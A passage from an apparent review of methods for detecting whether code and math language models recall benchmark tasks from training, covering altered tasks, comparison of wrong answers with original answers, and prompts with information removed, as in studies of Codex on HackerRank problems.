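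Those figures come from ordinary functions, not nearby tasks, but they cast doubt on whether HMI's mixture of text and structure can show that a failed program still does the old job. Running the code took Meeus and colleagues a lot of work because the functions they studied had no ready-made tests. An AI agent had to build a working environment for each one, which took about two minutes per Python function. MBPP+ and BigCodeBench come with tests, so checking whether a failed program still does the old job would take very little work.

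In mathematics, comparing a wrong answer with the old one serves the same purpose. Huang and colleagues did this for both the simple and the hard edits. On the simple versions, which change a few numbers, the wrong answers usually differed from the old ones. None of o1-mini's 14 errors matched the old answer, and only 13 of Llama-3.1-8B's 191 did.

A model could solve the old task without recalling a solution. If it missed the word "smallest", it could write a new program for the k largest numbers, and that program would pass all the old tests. The check shows whether a model answered the old question or answered the new one badly. To find out whether memory was responsible, researchers would also need to run the check on a similar model that had never seen the old task. Meeus and colleagues had such a model but no altered tasks, and the studies of altered code lacked one.

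Removing information from a task, instead of changing it, avoids the problem of adaptation and allows the old tests to be reused. Karmakar and colleagues deleted the description of the input and output format from 100 HackerRank problems, and Codex's programs passed HackerRank's own tests for 84 of them. Many such formats are conventional, so a good guesser would get some right. Codex also solved 33 problems from prompts that didn't state the goal, which is stronger evidence of recall. Bad wording, extra difficulty and inattention all make a model fail, so they can't explain why Codex passed the tests for a task that the prompt didn't describe.
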